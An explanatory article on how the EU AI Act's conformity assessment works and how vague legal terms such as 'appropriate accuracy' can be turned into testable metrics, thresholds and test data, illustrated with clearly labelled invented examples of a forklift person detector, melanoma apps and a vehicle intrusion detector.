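# Measurable requirements for assessing AI systems, and the problem of software that changes after it is tested

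## How conformity assessment works and what it asks of AI systems

Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process, service or organisation meets requirements set in advance. Lifts, toys and pacemakers go through it, and most people know it from the small mark on the underside of an appliance. The European Union extended it to artificial intelligence with the AI Act of 2024. The Act's rules for the riskier systems take effect in 2027 and 2028.

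An electric kettle is an ordinary example of conformity assessment. EU law requires, in broad terms, that electrical equipment be safe. A technical standard specifies how much current may leak to metal that a user can touch, how hot the handle may become, and what must happen when the kettle boils dry. It gives a limit and a test for each. An engineer tests a sample kettle and records the readings in a report. If every reading is within its limit, the manufacturer files the report with the design documents, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the kettles that leave the factory. The CE mark is therefore the manufacturer's own statement. EU law does not require an outside body to confirm it for a kettle, although many manufacturers pay an independent laboratory to do the testing.

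This works because another laboratory testing the same kettle against the same standard would almost certainly reach the same verdict. It also works because, apart from wear, the kettle in the kitchen a year later is the same as the one the engineer tested.

A program that ranks job applications, a use that the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists as high-risk, is harder to assess than a kettle. The AI Act requires such a program to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. One assessor might measure how often the program agrees with experienced recruiters, another how well the people it recommended later did in the job, and the same program could pass one test and fail the other. The program also changes after it is tested, when the provider (the Act's word for the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name) retrains it or replaces the model underneath. Even if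 nobody changes the program, applicants may start writing their CVs with chatbots, and an accuracy figure from last year's CVs then no longer reflects the applications the program receives.

### Who assesses, and by what means

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) takes its legal definition of conformity assessment from a 2008 EU regulation, under which the object assessed may be a product, process, service, system, person or body. The method depends on the object. Testing determines a characteristic by a set procedure, as with the kettle's leakage current. Inspection examines the object against requirements and can involve a good deal of professional judgement. In an audit, the assessor uses records, interviews and observation to gather evidence on whether an organisation does what it is supposed to do. Certification follows such work, when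 an independent body formally states that the object meets the requirements.

The first party is the supplier of the object being assessed, the second party is anyone with a user's interest in it, such as a buyer, and a third party is independent of both. The kettle manufacturer's declaration is a first-party statement, a hospital that audits its supplier acts as a second party, and certification always comes from a third party.

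Accreditation is how third-party assessors are themselves assessed. Each EU state has a single national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority that attests that a laboratory or certifier is competent for a specific activity. The standard depends on the activity: ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories, 17020 for inspection bodies, 17021-1 for auditors of management systems and 17065 for certifiers of products, services and processes. Competence in one activity does not imply competence in another. Jacobs and colleagues point out that accreditation for management systems alone does not qualify a body to assess a technical system, and that inspection bodies lack the competence to assess a quality management system. A notified body is an assessor that an EU state has formally appointed to carry out third-party assessments under EU product law, and accreditation is the preferred way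 to prove its competence.

### Assessing a product and assessing an organisation

A management system is the set of responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation runs its work. An auditor who certifies one confirms that the company has, for example, a procedure for testing every software release and follows it, but not that any particular release is accurate. A product test gives a result for one version but no information on how the company will handle the next. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, concerns the organisation, so a company can hold a certificate under it even if no outsider has ever measured how well its products perform.

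Jacobs and colleagues argue that AI systems need both kinds of assessment. If a system keeps learning, or is too opaque for its behaviour to be predicted, a one-time examination of the product is inconclusive. The assessor must also examine how the organisation handles changing behaviour and unforeseen events, and must return, because only later checks can show whether the company still follows its procedures and the system still meets the requirements. ISO/IEC 17000, the field's vocabulary standard, supports this by giving change in the assessed object over time as one reason for continued surveillance.

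All four writers work at the German Accreditation Body, which accredits outside assessors, so it is unsurprising that they favor outside surveillance, though they state that their views are not necessarily their employer's. Their argument holds up regardless of where they work. A test of a system's January version is evidence about its July version only if something connects the two, and the obvious candidate is the provider's way of working.

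### From legal requirement to presumption of conformity

The AI Act bans a few practices, leaves most systems largely unregulated, and requires conformity assessment only for systems it classes as high-risk. Articles 9 to 15 set out the requirements for these systems in very general terms, covering risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

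Harmonised standards are to supply the detail. The European Commission sends a request to the European standards organisations, in this case CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee JTC 21 is made up of experts from industry, academia and civil society. The Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards lists ten areas in the request: one for each of the subjects above, with accuracy and robustness counted separately, plus the provider's quality management system and conformity assessment itself. The committee writes the standards under drafting rules that call for objectively verifiable requirements. Commission officials observe the meetings but do not draft. Once CEN and CENELEC have published a standard, the Commission compares it with the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

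That citation gives the standard its legal effect. A system that complies with a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, so the burden of proof moves from the provider to any authority that doubts the system conforms. The presumption applies only to the legal requirements the standard covers, and an annex to each harmonised standard maps its clauses to those requirements. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that shows compliance another way has to argue from the wording of the law alone.

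CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international standard where one fits. The European Commission considers ISO/IEC 42001 a poor fit for the Act's quality management system because their goals and definitions differ, so it requested a new standard for that system.

### Which high-risk systems need an outside assessor

The AI Act contains two assessment procedures of its own. Under internal control (Annex VI), the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, without a notified body. Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses both, can run its own tests and monitors the quality management system afterwards. The route depends mainly on why the system counts as high-risk. The table follows the analysis by Jacobs and colleagues, updated with the changes that the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI,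 made to the Act in July 2026.

| Kind of system | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as remote identification or emotion recognition, where the provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications (a substitute that the Commission can adopt) | Provider chooses between internal control and a notified body |
| Biometrics where such standards are missing or the provider applies them only in part | Notified body |
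| Other uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement | Internal control |
| AI in products under the laws in Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices and lifts | The product law's own procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added |
| AI in products under the laws in Annex I, Section B, such as vehicles, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery | The sector's own law, into which the EU is to write matching requirements |

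So the program that ranks job applications reaches the market without an outside assessment. Its provider must monitor it in use, but Jacobs and colleagues note that internal control involves only a one-time assessment of the quality and monitoring systems, with no counterpart to the surveillance in Annex VII. The same applies to systems that mark exams or score credit applicants. This is hard to reconcile with the reason for surveillance, since a hiring program is no less likely to change than a face-recognition system.

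The weak point in the Act's rules for AI inside products is how they define high-risk. A safety component counts as high-risk only if the law covering the product requires a third-party assessment. Most custom-made medical devices are exempt from that assessment, even in device classes that normally require it, so the AI in them is not subject to the Act's high-risk requirements. Jacobs and colleagues call this a failure of legislative design.

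The adopted Omnibus largely resolves another of the four writers' concerns. Under the original Act, a notified body that assessed a product containing AI had to examine the AI system's technical documentation, but had to assess the provider's quality management system only if the product law required it. The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have added the quality system assessment and deleted the documentation rule, and the writers warned that some assessors could then have approved a product on organisational evidence alone. The text that the European Parliament and Council adopted keeps the documentation checks and adds both assessment and surveillance of the quality system.

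Some product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it applies harmonised standards. When the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems.

The Omnibus also allows notified bodies under the product laws in Section A to assess the AI in those products in the meantime, if they meet certain conditions. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The designation uses codes to identify the technologies a body is competent to assess. Systems that learn from their environment have their own code, and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision) comes under a code for emerging technologies.

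### The timetable and the standards in December 2026

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council said the delay was needed because standards were late and national authorities had been appointed late.

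According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, later extended to August 2025, and CEN and CENELEC missed both dates. They then adopted a faster procedure, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional and temporary. If the public enquiry on a draft has a positive outcome, the draft skips the formal vote. The committee deals with the comments in the next version, so the first edition of a standard may go into use with known objections still unanswered.

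The Commission has so far cited only one standard in the Official Journal, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July 2026. It gained legal effect on 14 October, the date that Digital Policy Alert, a website that tracks digital regulation, gives for the Commission's decision. EN 18286 covers the provider's quality management system rather than the AI system itself, so no provider can yet claim the presumption for a system's accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. If that were still the case when the duties begin, and the Commission had adopted no common specifications, every provider of a biometric system would need an outside assessor.

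On 21 October the European Parliament recorded all the other standards as still in development. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government, lists the main drafts as of July, which cover risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias, datasets, the evaluation of computer-vision systems and a framework for conformity assessment. None of the European drafts on the sheet has robustness in its title, though the sheet is only a selection. In November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to ensure that the drafting is more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

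For systems already on the market when the duties begin, the high-risk rules apply only if the design changes significantly after that date. Further units of the same type and model share this exemption. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Newer systems, which have already been assessed, must be assessed again after a "substantial modification". In many cases, the need for an assessment will therefore depend on whether the software has changed and by how much.

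### The United States

The United States has no general equivalent of this route. AI standards there are voluntary, including the AI Risk Management Framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, and much of the pressure to follow standards comes from buyers and insurers. Similarly, federal law does not require a safety laboratory's mark on the kettle, but large retailers generally expect one. Binding assessment comes from regulators of particular sectors. For example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, including devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can support its application by declaring that the device conforms to a standard the FDA recognises, but the FDA makes the decision, whereas in Europe a notified body usually would. No federal agency reviews programs that rank job applications before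 they go on sale.

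## What makes a requirement testable, and why that matters

By design, the kettle standard leaves the engineer almost nothing to decide. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) require their committees to follow a common rulebook, the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2. Its latest edition (ISO/IEC, 2021) defines a requirement as a statement of "objectively verifiable criteria". A maker that deviates from a requirement cannot claim to conform to the standard.

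### The drafting rules

A committee may include only requirements that somebody can verify. The Directives ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong" and "of adequate strength" because they are subjective. The AI Act's requirement for an "appropriate" level of accuracy would break the same rule, but the rule does not bind lawmakers, who left the detail to the standards.

ISO applies a stricter rule to claims about the future. Its standards may not specify a product's stability, reliability or lifetime unless a known test can verify the claim in a reasonably short time, and a manufacturer's guarantee is no substitute. A laboratory can test a kettle's durability by switching it on and off thousands of times in a few weeks, but it can't yet test a hiring program on next year's job applications. A requirement that the program stay accurate for a year would therefore be hard to get into an ISO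 standard.

Other rules concern wording. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission, so readers can tell which sentences they have to satisfy. The text must also make sense to qualified people who did not help write it. This is a useful check because committee members already know what they meant and may miss unclear wording.

The ISO/IEC Directives also call for requirements to describe performance rather than design wherever possible. In their example, "The table shall have four wooden legs" is a design requirement. A performance requirement would state how stable and strong the table has to be, and a designer could meet it with three steel legs. The Directives warn that a committee writing performance requirements can accidentally leave out an important feature, and that performance tests can be slow and expensive. They also prefer tests on the finished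 product to rules about how it is made, with exceptions such as pressure vessels, where someone has to inspect the manufacturing.

For most complex products, a complete list of performance requirements is impractical. A committee can then require the supplier to publish performance figures, measured in a specified way, without setting limits. The Directives do not allow this for health and safety, where a standard must set limits.

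### The five principles of ISO/IEC 17007

The Directives bind only ISO and IEC committees. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), the second edition of the guide numbered ISO/IEC 17007, offers similar advice to anyone who writes standards, regulations or codes of practice that assessors will use. It has five principles:

- **Separation.** Requirements for the product, methods for a single activity such as a test, and rules for the whole assessment should stand apart from one another. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), the draft of this edition, explains that different users of the same requirements may want different assessments. One regulator may accept a supplier's declaration where another demands a certificate.
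- **Neutrality.** The maker, the buyer and an independent body should each be able to assess the product against the same text.
- **A functional approach.** Every assessment goes through the same stages: choosing what to examine, establishing the facts, reviewing them and deciding, issuing a statement and, where needed, surveillance.
- **Comparability.** Different assessors should reach comparable results.
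- **Good practice.** Drafters should build on the existing international standards for laboratories, inspectors and certifiers.

A neutral requirement does not specify who assesses the system, so a regulator can decide that separately. This does not imply that a maker is as trustworthy as an independent laboratory. Checking for neutrality is also a good way to find weak clauses. If an outsider could verify a requirement only with training data that the provider keeps secret, then in practice only the provider can assess it, even if the wording allows anyone to.

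Vague wording most directly damages the principle of comparability. The first edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2009), called for enough clarity and detail to make results "comparable and reproducible", whichever party does the assessment. ISO's *Conformity assessment for standards writers*, a booklet from 2016, turns this into a checklist. A requirement should state a result, with limits and tolerances where they matter. A test method should cover the choice and preparation of samples, the equipment, the data to record, the limits for acceptance and rejection, and the tolerable measurement uncertainty.

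### How a vague clause can empty a certificate

The argument for such strict requirements is that an ambiguous clause lets competent assessors disagree about the same product. The verdict then depends on which assessor the maker chooses, so makers look for lenient ones, and eventually the certificate gives buyers, courts and foreign regulators little information. Evidence supports some of these steps, while others rest on reasoning.

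The wording alone shows that competent assessors can disagree, as with the hiring program and its "appropriate" accuracy. Finding out how often they do in practice requires data, which ISO/IEC's drafting rules don't provide. The rules are based on the assumption that the problem exists.

The verdict depends on the choice of assessor only if the disagreement between assessors is also predictable. If assessors differ at random, a maker gains nothing by preferring one, although it can keep trying others until one approves the product. If one assessor always reads "appropriate" generously, the choice decides the outcome. Under the AI Act's internal control procedure, the provider assesses its own product, so it can adopt whichever reading the product satisfies.

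The evidence that assessors are lenient with paying customers comes from vehicle inspections. Barahona, Montero and Skorin, in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, studied private inspection stations in Chile and found that misreporting appeared as soon as stations had to compete. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found a sudden drop in the distribution of emissions readings exactly at the legal limit. When the state tightened the limit, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed straight away.

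But an emissions limit is a precise number, so inspectors can be lenient even when a requirement is unambiguous. Precision doesn't prevent leniency by itself, but it makes leniency detectable. Pierce and Snyder could find the drop because there was a measured quantity with a set limit. Had the rule been "sufficiently clean", a generous inspector would have been exercising judgement, and the researchers would have had no limit to compare the results against.

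A certificate tells a buyer less when the assessor is lenient. Suppose that 50 of 100 systems are good enough. A strict assessor passes 45 of the good ones and 5 of the bad ones, so 90% of certified systems are good. A lenient assessor passes all 50 good ones and 40 bad ones. If every maker goes to the lenient assessor, only 56% of certified systems are good, compared with the 50% a buyer could have assumed without a certificate. There is also some evidence for this effect. Barahona and colleagues found that giving each local market to a single inspector lowered approval rates and permanently reduced vehicle emissions, which suggests that many of the cars that passed earlier should have failed.

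The consequences for courts and foreign regulators are inferred from reasoning. A judge who has to decide whether a product was "adequate" must first hear experts argue over what the word means, and a foreign regulator who cannot tell what the assessor measured has to repeat the tests.

How well the evidence from cars carries over to AI depends on who is harmed when a test gives the wrong result. Drivers want their cars to pass emissions tests, but other people breathe the exhaust. Barahona and colleagues consider the temptation to misreport especially strong where the harm does not fall on customers. This is true of hiring software, which employers buy but which harms the applicants it wrongly rejects. A company that buys software to detect fraud against itself has much more reason to want an honest test.

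### Rewriting one clause

Suppose a standard for forklift trucks covers software that watches a camera and raises an alarm when somebody is in the way. The first draft reads: "The detector shall be sufficiently accurate." A testable version might read:

> The detector shall raise an alarm for at least 98% of images that show a person and for no more than 2% of images that do not. These limits apply to adults who stand, walk or crouch 2 m to 10 m from the truck in an indoor warehouse lit at 50 lux or more. The tester shall run the detector once, with its factory settings, on every image in test set W, version 2.1. The detector passes if the lower one-sided 95% confidence limit for the first rate is at least 98% and the upper one-sided 95% confidence limit for the second rate is at most 2%.

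The figures and the test set are invented. Each addition removes a particular dispute.

| Addition | Dispute it removes |
|---|---|
| Population: adults, three postures, a range of distances and a minimum light level | The buyer complains that the detector missed a child in a dark yard, and the maker replies that it was never meant for yards |
| Test data: test set W | Two laboratories use their own photographs, one set easier than the other, and get different results |
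| Version of the data: 2.1 | The owner of the test set adds harder images, and a detector that passed in spring fails in autumn although nobody has touched it |
| Metric: separate rates for images with and without a person | One laboratory counts all correct answers together. If 95% of the images show an empty aisle, a detector that never raises an alarm scores 95% |
| Threshold: 98% and 2% | The maker considers 96% sufficient and the buyer does not |
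| Confidence level: 95% | The detector finds the person in 983 of 1,000 images, which is above 98%. A detector with a true rate of 97.5% would do that well roughly one time in twenty |
| Procedure: one run, factory settings, every image | A laboratory drops the blurred images, raises the sensitivity or repeats the test until the detector passes |

The version number is easy to forget. ISO explains in its booklet that, by convention, a reference without one means the latest version, with all its amendments. A committee that omits the number therefore agrees in advance to every future change in the test.

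The new clause is neutral about who runs the test and does not specify how the software works inside. But a detector that uses radar cannot be tested on photographs, so the choice of test data reintroduces a design requirement. The committee could avoid this by testing with people or dummies in a real warehouse, but that would cost much more and vary more between laboratories.

### The argument in AI policy

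The case for measurable requirements appeared early in US federal AI policy. In response to a presidential order, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prepared *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), a plan for how federal agencies should take part in writing AI standards. It lists a preference for performance-based over prescriptive requirements among the features agencies should look for in a standard, so that developers can meet the standard in different ways. As with the table with three steel legs, prescribing a design would have ruled out alternatives, and in AI nobody yet knew which designs would last.

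The plan also quotes the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, on why evaluation needs common standards. The think tank gives the example of a law that requires transparency in judicial decisions. It argued that without a standard that defines algorithmic transparency and a way to measure it, it can be "prohibitively difficult" to judge objectively whether a system meets the requirement or does better than a rival. It worried that this would discourage buyers. The argument for objectivity therefore came partly from people who wanted more AI in use, and accepting it does not require favoring regulation.

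NIST had developed standard tests for emergency-response robots, which buyers used to compare models and developers used to see what their machines could do. But it described standards for qualities such as safety and explainability as at a formative stage and in need of more research, and wrote that the ability to measure the trustworthiness of AI systems was limited.

By 2026 the EU had made many of these qualities legal duties, and the question had become what would count as a reproducible test of an AI system. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) starts from the assumption behind all standardisation, that independent parties who apply the same method get consistent results. Many AI systems put this assumption in doubt, because the same model can give different outputs to the same input. A laboratory can suppress the variation by fixing the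 hardware, the software versions and the random seed (the number from which a program generates its chance choices), but the system then often no longer behaves as it does in real use.

Bisconti and Galisai propose redefining reproducibility so that the measured property, such as the detection rate, should stay stable when conditions vary in a controlled way, even if two laboratories get different outputs. The tester first takes a baseline measurement with seeds and versions fixed, then changes conditions in ways that resemble real use and records how far the result moves. Laboratories report the variation between runs and between hardware set-ups, and give confidence intervals for safety-relevant figures. The provider supplies a packaged test environment so that outsiders can repeat the work. Bisconti and Galisai report no trial of the method in competing laboratories, but their proposal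 does show that requirements can be measurable even when outputs are random, as long as the standard defines how much variation is acceptable.

Bisconti and Galisai would also divide the work between two layers of standards. General AI standards would define families of tests and the evidence a provider has to keep. Sector standards would set the thresholds, because an error rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. Under this plan, the general standard would describe how to measure a detection rate, and the forklift standard would set the required rate at 98%.

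That division of labour seems right, but it leaves a gap until the sector standards exist. A provider that follows only the general layer can prove that it measured its system properly but not that the result was good enough, because no one has said what good enough is, and the provider is left to decide what "appropriate" means.

### Objections to precise requirements

Many engineers worry that fixing a number too early will lock in an immature method. NIST warned that premature standards can be unfit for their purpose and impede innovation, but that late ones can also fail because established companies have by then built around their own technology. The usual remedies are to update standards regularly and to specify performance rather than methods, so that methods can improve while the requirement stays the same. ISO and IEC also have a provisional format, the Technical Specification, for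 subjects still under technical development, and their Directives permit competing specifications on the same subject.

These replies are weaker in the EU than elsewhere, because a revised standard has no legal effect there until the Commission has cited the new edition. If citations continue at their pace so far, a test set could be obsolete before its replacement takes legal effect. Keeping the thresholds and test data in a separate document, as the separation principle suggests, would at least make each revision smaller.

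Another objection is that makers will work to meet the number and neglect the aim behind it. The emissions readings clustered just inside the legal limit suggest this risk, and Bisconti and Galisai note that AI benchmarks often reward surface patterns, with performance dropping sharply after small changes in the data. They recommend periodically refreshing the test cases and having people independent of the developers add adversarial tests. However, if test set W changes every year, a pass this year means something different from a pass last year, while leaving it unchanged lets developers learn it. A committee can reduce this problem by keeping the images secret, retiring each version on a known date and running some detectors on both the old and new versions to see how the scores relate. Making the requirement vague would not help, because the maker would then choose the number as well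 as work to meet it.

A clause can be precise and still leave out something important. Suppose that crouching people appear in 1% of the test images that show a person. A detector that misses all of them can still reach 99% and pass, even though crouching workers may be the ones the driver is least likely to see. ISO asks for requirements that are "valid" as well as objective and specific, and the Directives warn against leaving out important features, but a committee can't learn from either instruction which features it has forgotten.

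While a standard is being drafted, a precise mistake is easier to find and correct than a vague requirement. Anyone who reads the forklift clause can ask about crouching workers and propose a separate limit for them, whereas "sufficiently accurate" gives a critic nothing specific to correct. Once the standard has legal force, the mistake is harder to challenge. If the Commission cites a standard that contains the wrong test, every detector that passes has a presumption of conformity, and an authority that doubts one of them has to prove its case against a product that did what the standard required.

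## Turning legal words such as "appropriate accuracy" into a metric and a threshold

A committee can replace "sufficiently accurate" with a metric and a threshold for a forklift detector because it knows the machine, the place and the danger. Legislators left such numbers out of the AI Act because its wording had to cover cancer detectors, lifts and hiring programs.

### What Articles 9 and 15 require

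Article 15 (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page) requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article gives no figures for any of these requirements. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but sets no deadline.

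Article 9 comes closer to describing a test. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must test a system before selling it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The requirement to define these beforehand matters because a provider that picks its threshold after seeing the score can always pass. But the article doesn't define "probabilistic thresholds". The phrase most naturally means a limit on how often the system may be wrong, perhaps with a confidence level like the one in the forklift clause. The article also doesn't specify who defines the metrics, so without a standard the provider does.

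The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official text, shows that the Omnibus did not change the wording of either article. But it did add a rule that a system meeting certain conditions under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. There is no equivalent rule for accuracy or robustness.

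Even the word "accuracy" is ambiguous. In machine learning it usually means the share of answers that are correct. In its request for standards, the Commission uses it more broadly, to mean a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, and warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) highlights this difference. Because of it, a provider can't comply just by reporting the share of correct answers. The provider's technical documentation has to list the metrics used, justify them, and give accuracy levels for relevant groups of people.

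EU product laws leave technical detail to standards so that the laws don't go out of date. But according to the Commission's guide to these laws, their wording should still be precise enough for authorities to judge compliance when no standard exists. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that "appropriate" accuracy is precise enough. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) also find legal shortcomings in the rest of the Act's article on accuracy.

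A European draft standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, is supposed to help, but the committee was still writing it in January 2026. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover how to select and validate metrics and what to document, but they do not expect it to specify how accurate a system has to be.

### From a legal term to a number

Operationalisation means turning an abstract quality into something people can observe and measure. For the AI Act, this involves choosing a sub-requirement within the legal term, a property that shows whether a system meets it, a metric for that property, data to measure it on, and a threshold. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) covers the early steps for the high-risk rules in general.

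The researchers, from institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden, grouped the Act's obligations under eleven headings. Seven come from ethics guidelines that a Commission expert group wrote before the Act. The other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. The researchers divided the headings into 48 sub-requirements and looked for a recognised way to check each one. They drew on ISO and IEC standards, data-protection law and a manual for AI auditors from the professional association ISACA, and used well-cited research where those sources gave no technical procedure. This produced 66 checks, each labelled by what the assessor examines (data, model, processes or final product) and by whether it tests the system's behaviour or is a "control", such as a procedure or a document.

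Article 15 falls under the heading "technical robustness and safety". The only check listed there for the sub-requirement "accuracy and uncertainty" is model calibration, in which the assessor reviews whether the system's confidence scores match its performance. In a well-calibrated system, for example, about 80% of the cases given an 80% probability turn out to be positive. Buscemi and colleagues tried the mapping on a system they are analysing with the Swedish vehicle maker Scania. The system monitors a vehicle's internal network for signs of a cyberattack. For calibration, they note that the performance metrics include confidence intervals and that engineers can adjust the thresholds for the system's rules.

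By this point the check no longer matches the legal term. If one message in a hundred belongs to an attack, a detector that gives every message a 1% probability is perfectly calibrated but never singles out an attack. A confidence interval doesn't demonstrate calibration, since it only describes how precisely a rate was measured. A more useful entry, under technical documentation, is that Scania's file should contain the system's detection rate, its delay under heavy traffic and its robustness to noise. The table shows the steps from that requirement to an invented threshold.

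| Step | For the intrusion detector | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Legal term | "Appropriate level of accuracy" | Article 15 |
| Sub-requirement | Accuracy and uncertainty | Buscemi and colleagues |
| Observable property | The system raises an alert when somebody attacks the network | Implied by the Scania case |
| Metric | Detection rate, the share of attacks that trigger an alert | The Scania case |
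| Test data | Recorded vehicle traffic that contains listed types of attack | The Scania case, in outline |
| Threshold | At least 95% of attacks, and at most one false alert per 100 hours of driving | Invented for this example |

Flaws in the test data can undermine all the other steps, as with the crouching workers in the forklift example. Buscemi and colleagues say the documentation should record limitations such as thin coverage of rare timing attacks.

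Of the 66 checks in the mapping, 53 are controls and only 13 are tests, so an assessor could complete most of the list without running the system. The imbalance partly reflects the Act, much of which concerns organisation and paperwork. Buscemi and colleagues describe the mapping as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive and invite sectors to add their own metrics. They hope it will prevent different countries from checking the same legal duty in different ways. It may well do so, but a single case study can't show whether two teams using it would reach the same verdict.

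Controls can also be very easy to agree on. *Article 15*, a page from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists yes-or-no checks for the article, such as whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits. Two assessors would rarely disagree about whether a document exists. But a cancer detector that misses half of all cancers would pass that check as long as its documentation reported the miss rate.

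### Choosing a metric means choosing which errors matter

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of an app that claims "99.8% accuracy" in detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Because melanoma is so rare, a program that never flags it could score about as well.

Suppose two programs, A and B, check the same 10,000 people, of whom 100 have melanoma. Program A misses 20 melanomas and raises 200 false alarms, while program B misses 5 and raises 500. The table compares them with a program that never raises an alarm. All the figures are invented.

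| | Never raises an alarm | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed melanomas | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| False alarms | 0 | 200 | 500 |
| Accuracy (share of correct answers) | 99.00% | 97.80% | 94.95% |
| Total cost if a miss counts as 1 false alarm | 100 | 220 | 505 |
| Total cost if a miss counts as 50 false alarms | 5,000 | 1,200 | 750 |

If every error counts the same, A scores better than B, and the useless program scores better than both. If each missed melanoma instead counts as much as *w* false alarms, the weighted error total is 20*w* + 200 for A and 5*w* + 500 for B. These totals are equal when 15*w* = 300, or *w* = 20. Anyone who considers a missed melanoma worse than 20 false alarms should prefer B, and anyone who considers it less bad should prefer A. More testing wouldn't settle which program is better, because the two sides already agree on how many errors each program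 makes.

A ready-made metric also contains a weight, though a less visible one. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the ill people whom the program flags and the healthy people whom it clears. B scores 95% and A scores 89%, so B ranks first. Because this group has 99 healthy people for every ill one, one missed melanoma lowers the score as much as 99 false alarms.

The F1 score combines recall (the share of melanomas found) with precision (the share of alarms that are correct), and it ranks A first. Developers can give recall more weight by raising a setting called β. At β = 2, the usual choice for treating recall as twice as important as precision, A still ranks first. B scores higher only when β exceeds about 3.7. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that β does not act linearly, which may make it hard for a developer to express a preference through it and for an auditor to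 work out what that preference was.

One objection is that no such weight should exist. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that using one assumes people can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service, which is ethically controversial. A committee that shares this concern could set a separate limit for each kind of error, as the forklift clause did. It would still be trading one kind of error against the other, but more visibly. Only B would pass with limits of 10 missed melanomas and 600 false alarms, and only A would pass with limits of 25 and 300.

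The choice of test data also affects the result. Developers often divide their data so that the test set has the same proportions of groups such as women and ill people as the whole collection. Doing this for sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis together requires a very large collection. Matching each trait separately may give a poor estimate of the program's performance for a combination such as black women. When several photographs come from the same patient, the developer must also choose whether to divide the data by photograph or by patient. Dividing by patient gives a better estimate of the program's performance on new patients, but makes it harder to balance the kinds of image.

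An obvious starting point for the threshold is how well people do the same task. But dermatologists differ in accuracy, so the provider has to decide whether to match the average one or the best. The threshold can also depend on how the software is used. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a hospital where dermatologists examine high-risk patients every year, while everybody else depends on a general practitioner noticing a suspicious mole. A program that replaced the dermatologists would have to outperform them, but one that only supported the general practitioners could be less accurate and still be useful.

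The Act's main safeguard is requiring providers to justify their metrics in writing. Small and medium-sized companies, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may supply simplified technical documentation, using a form that the Commission is to draw up. It would help if the form required the reasons for choosing a metric as well as the score.

### Whether the metric measures the right thing

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the quality it is said to measure. A measurement can be precise without having it. Suppose a hiring program is tested by how often it agrees with experienced recruiters. Two laboratories with the same CVs would get the same figure, but that figure measures how well the program imitates recruiters. If recruiters tend to overlook good candidates with unusual careers, the program gets its best score by overlooking them too.

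Nobody can observe suitability for a job directly, so researchers look for indirect evidence that a test of it is valid. They check convergent validity by comparing the test with other measures of the same quality, which should give similar results. They check discriminant validity by looking for correlations between the test's scores and things the scores should not depend on. For example, if a test of hiring programs gave its best scores to whichever program preferred long CVs, it would probably be measuring the wrong thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

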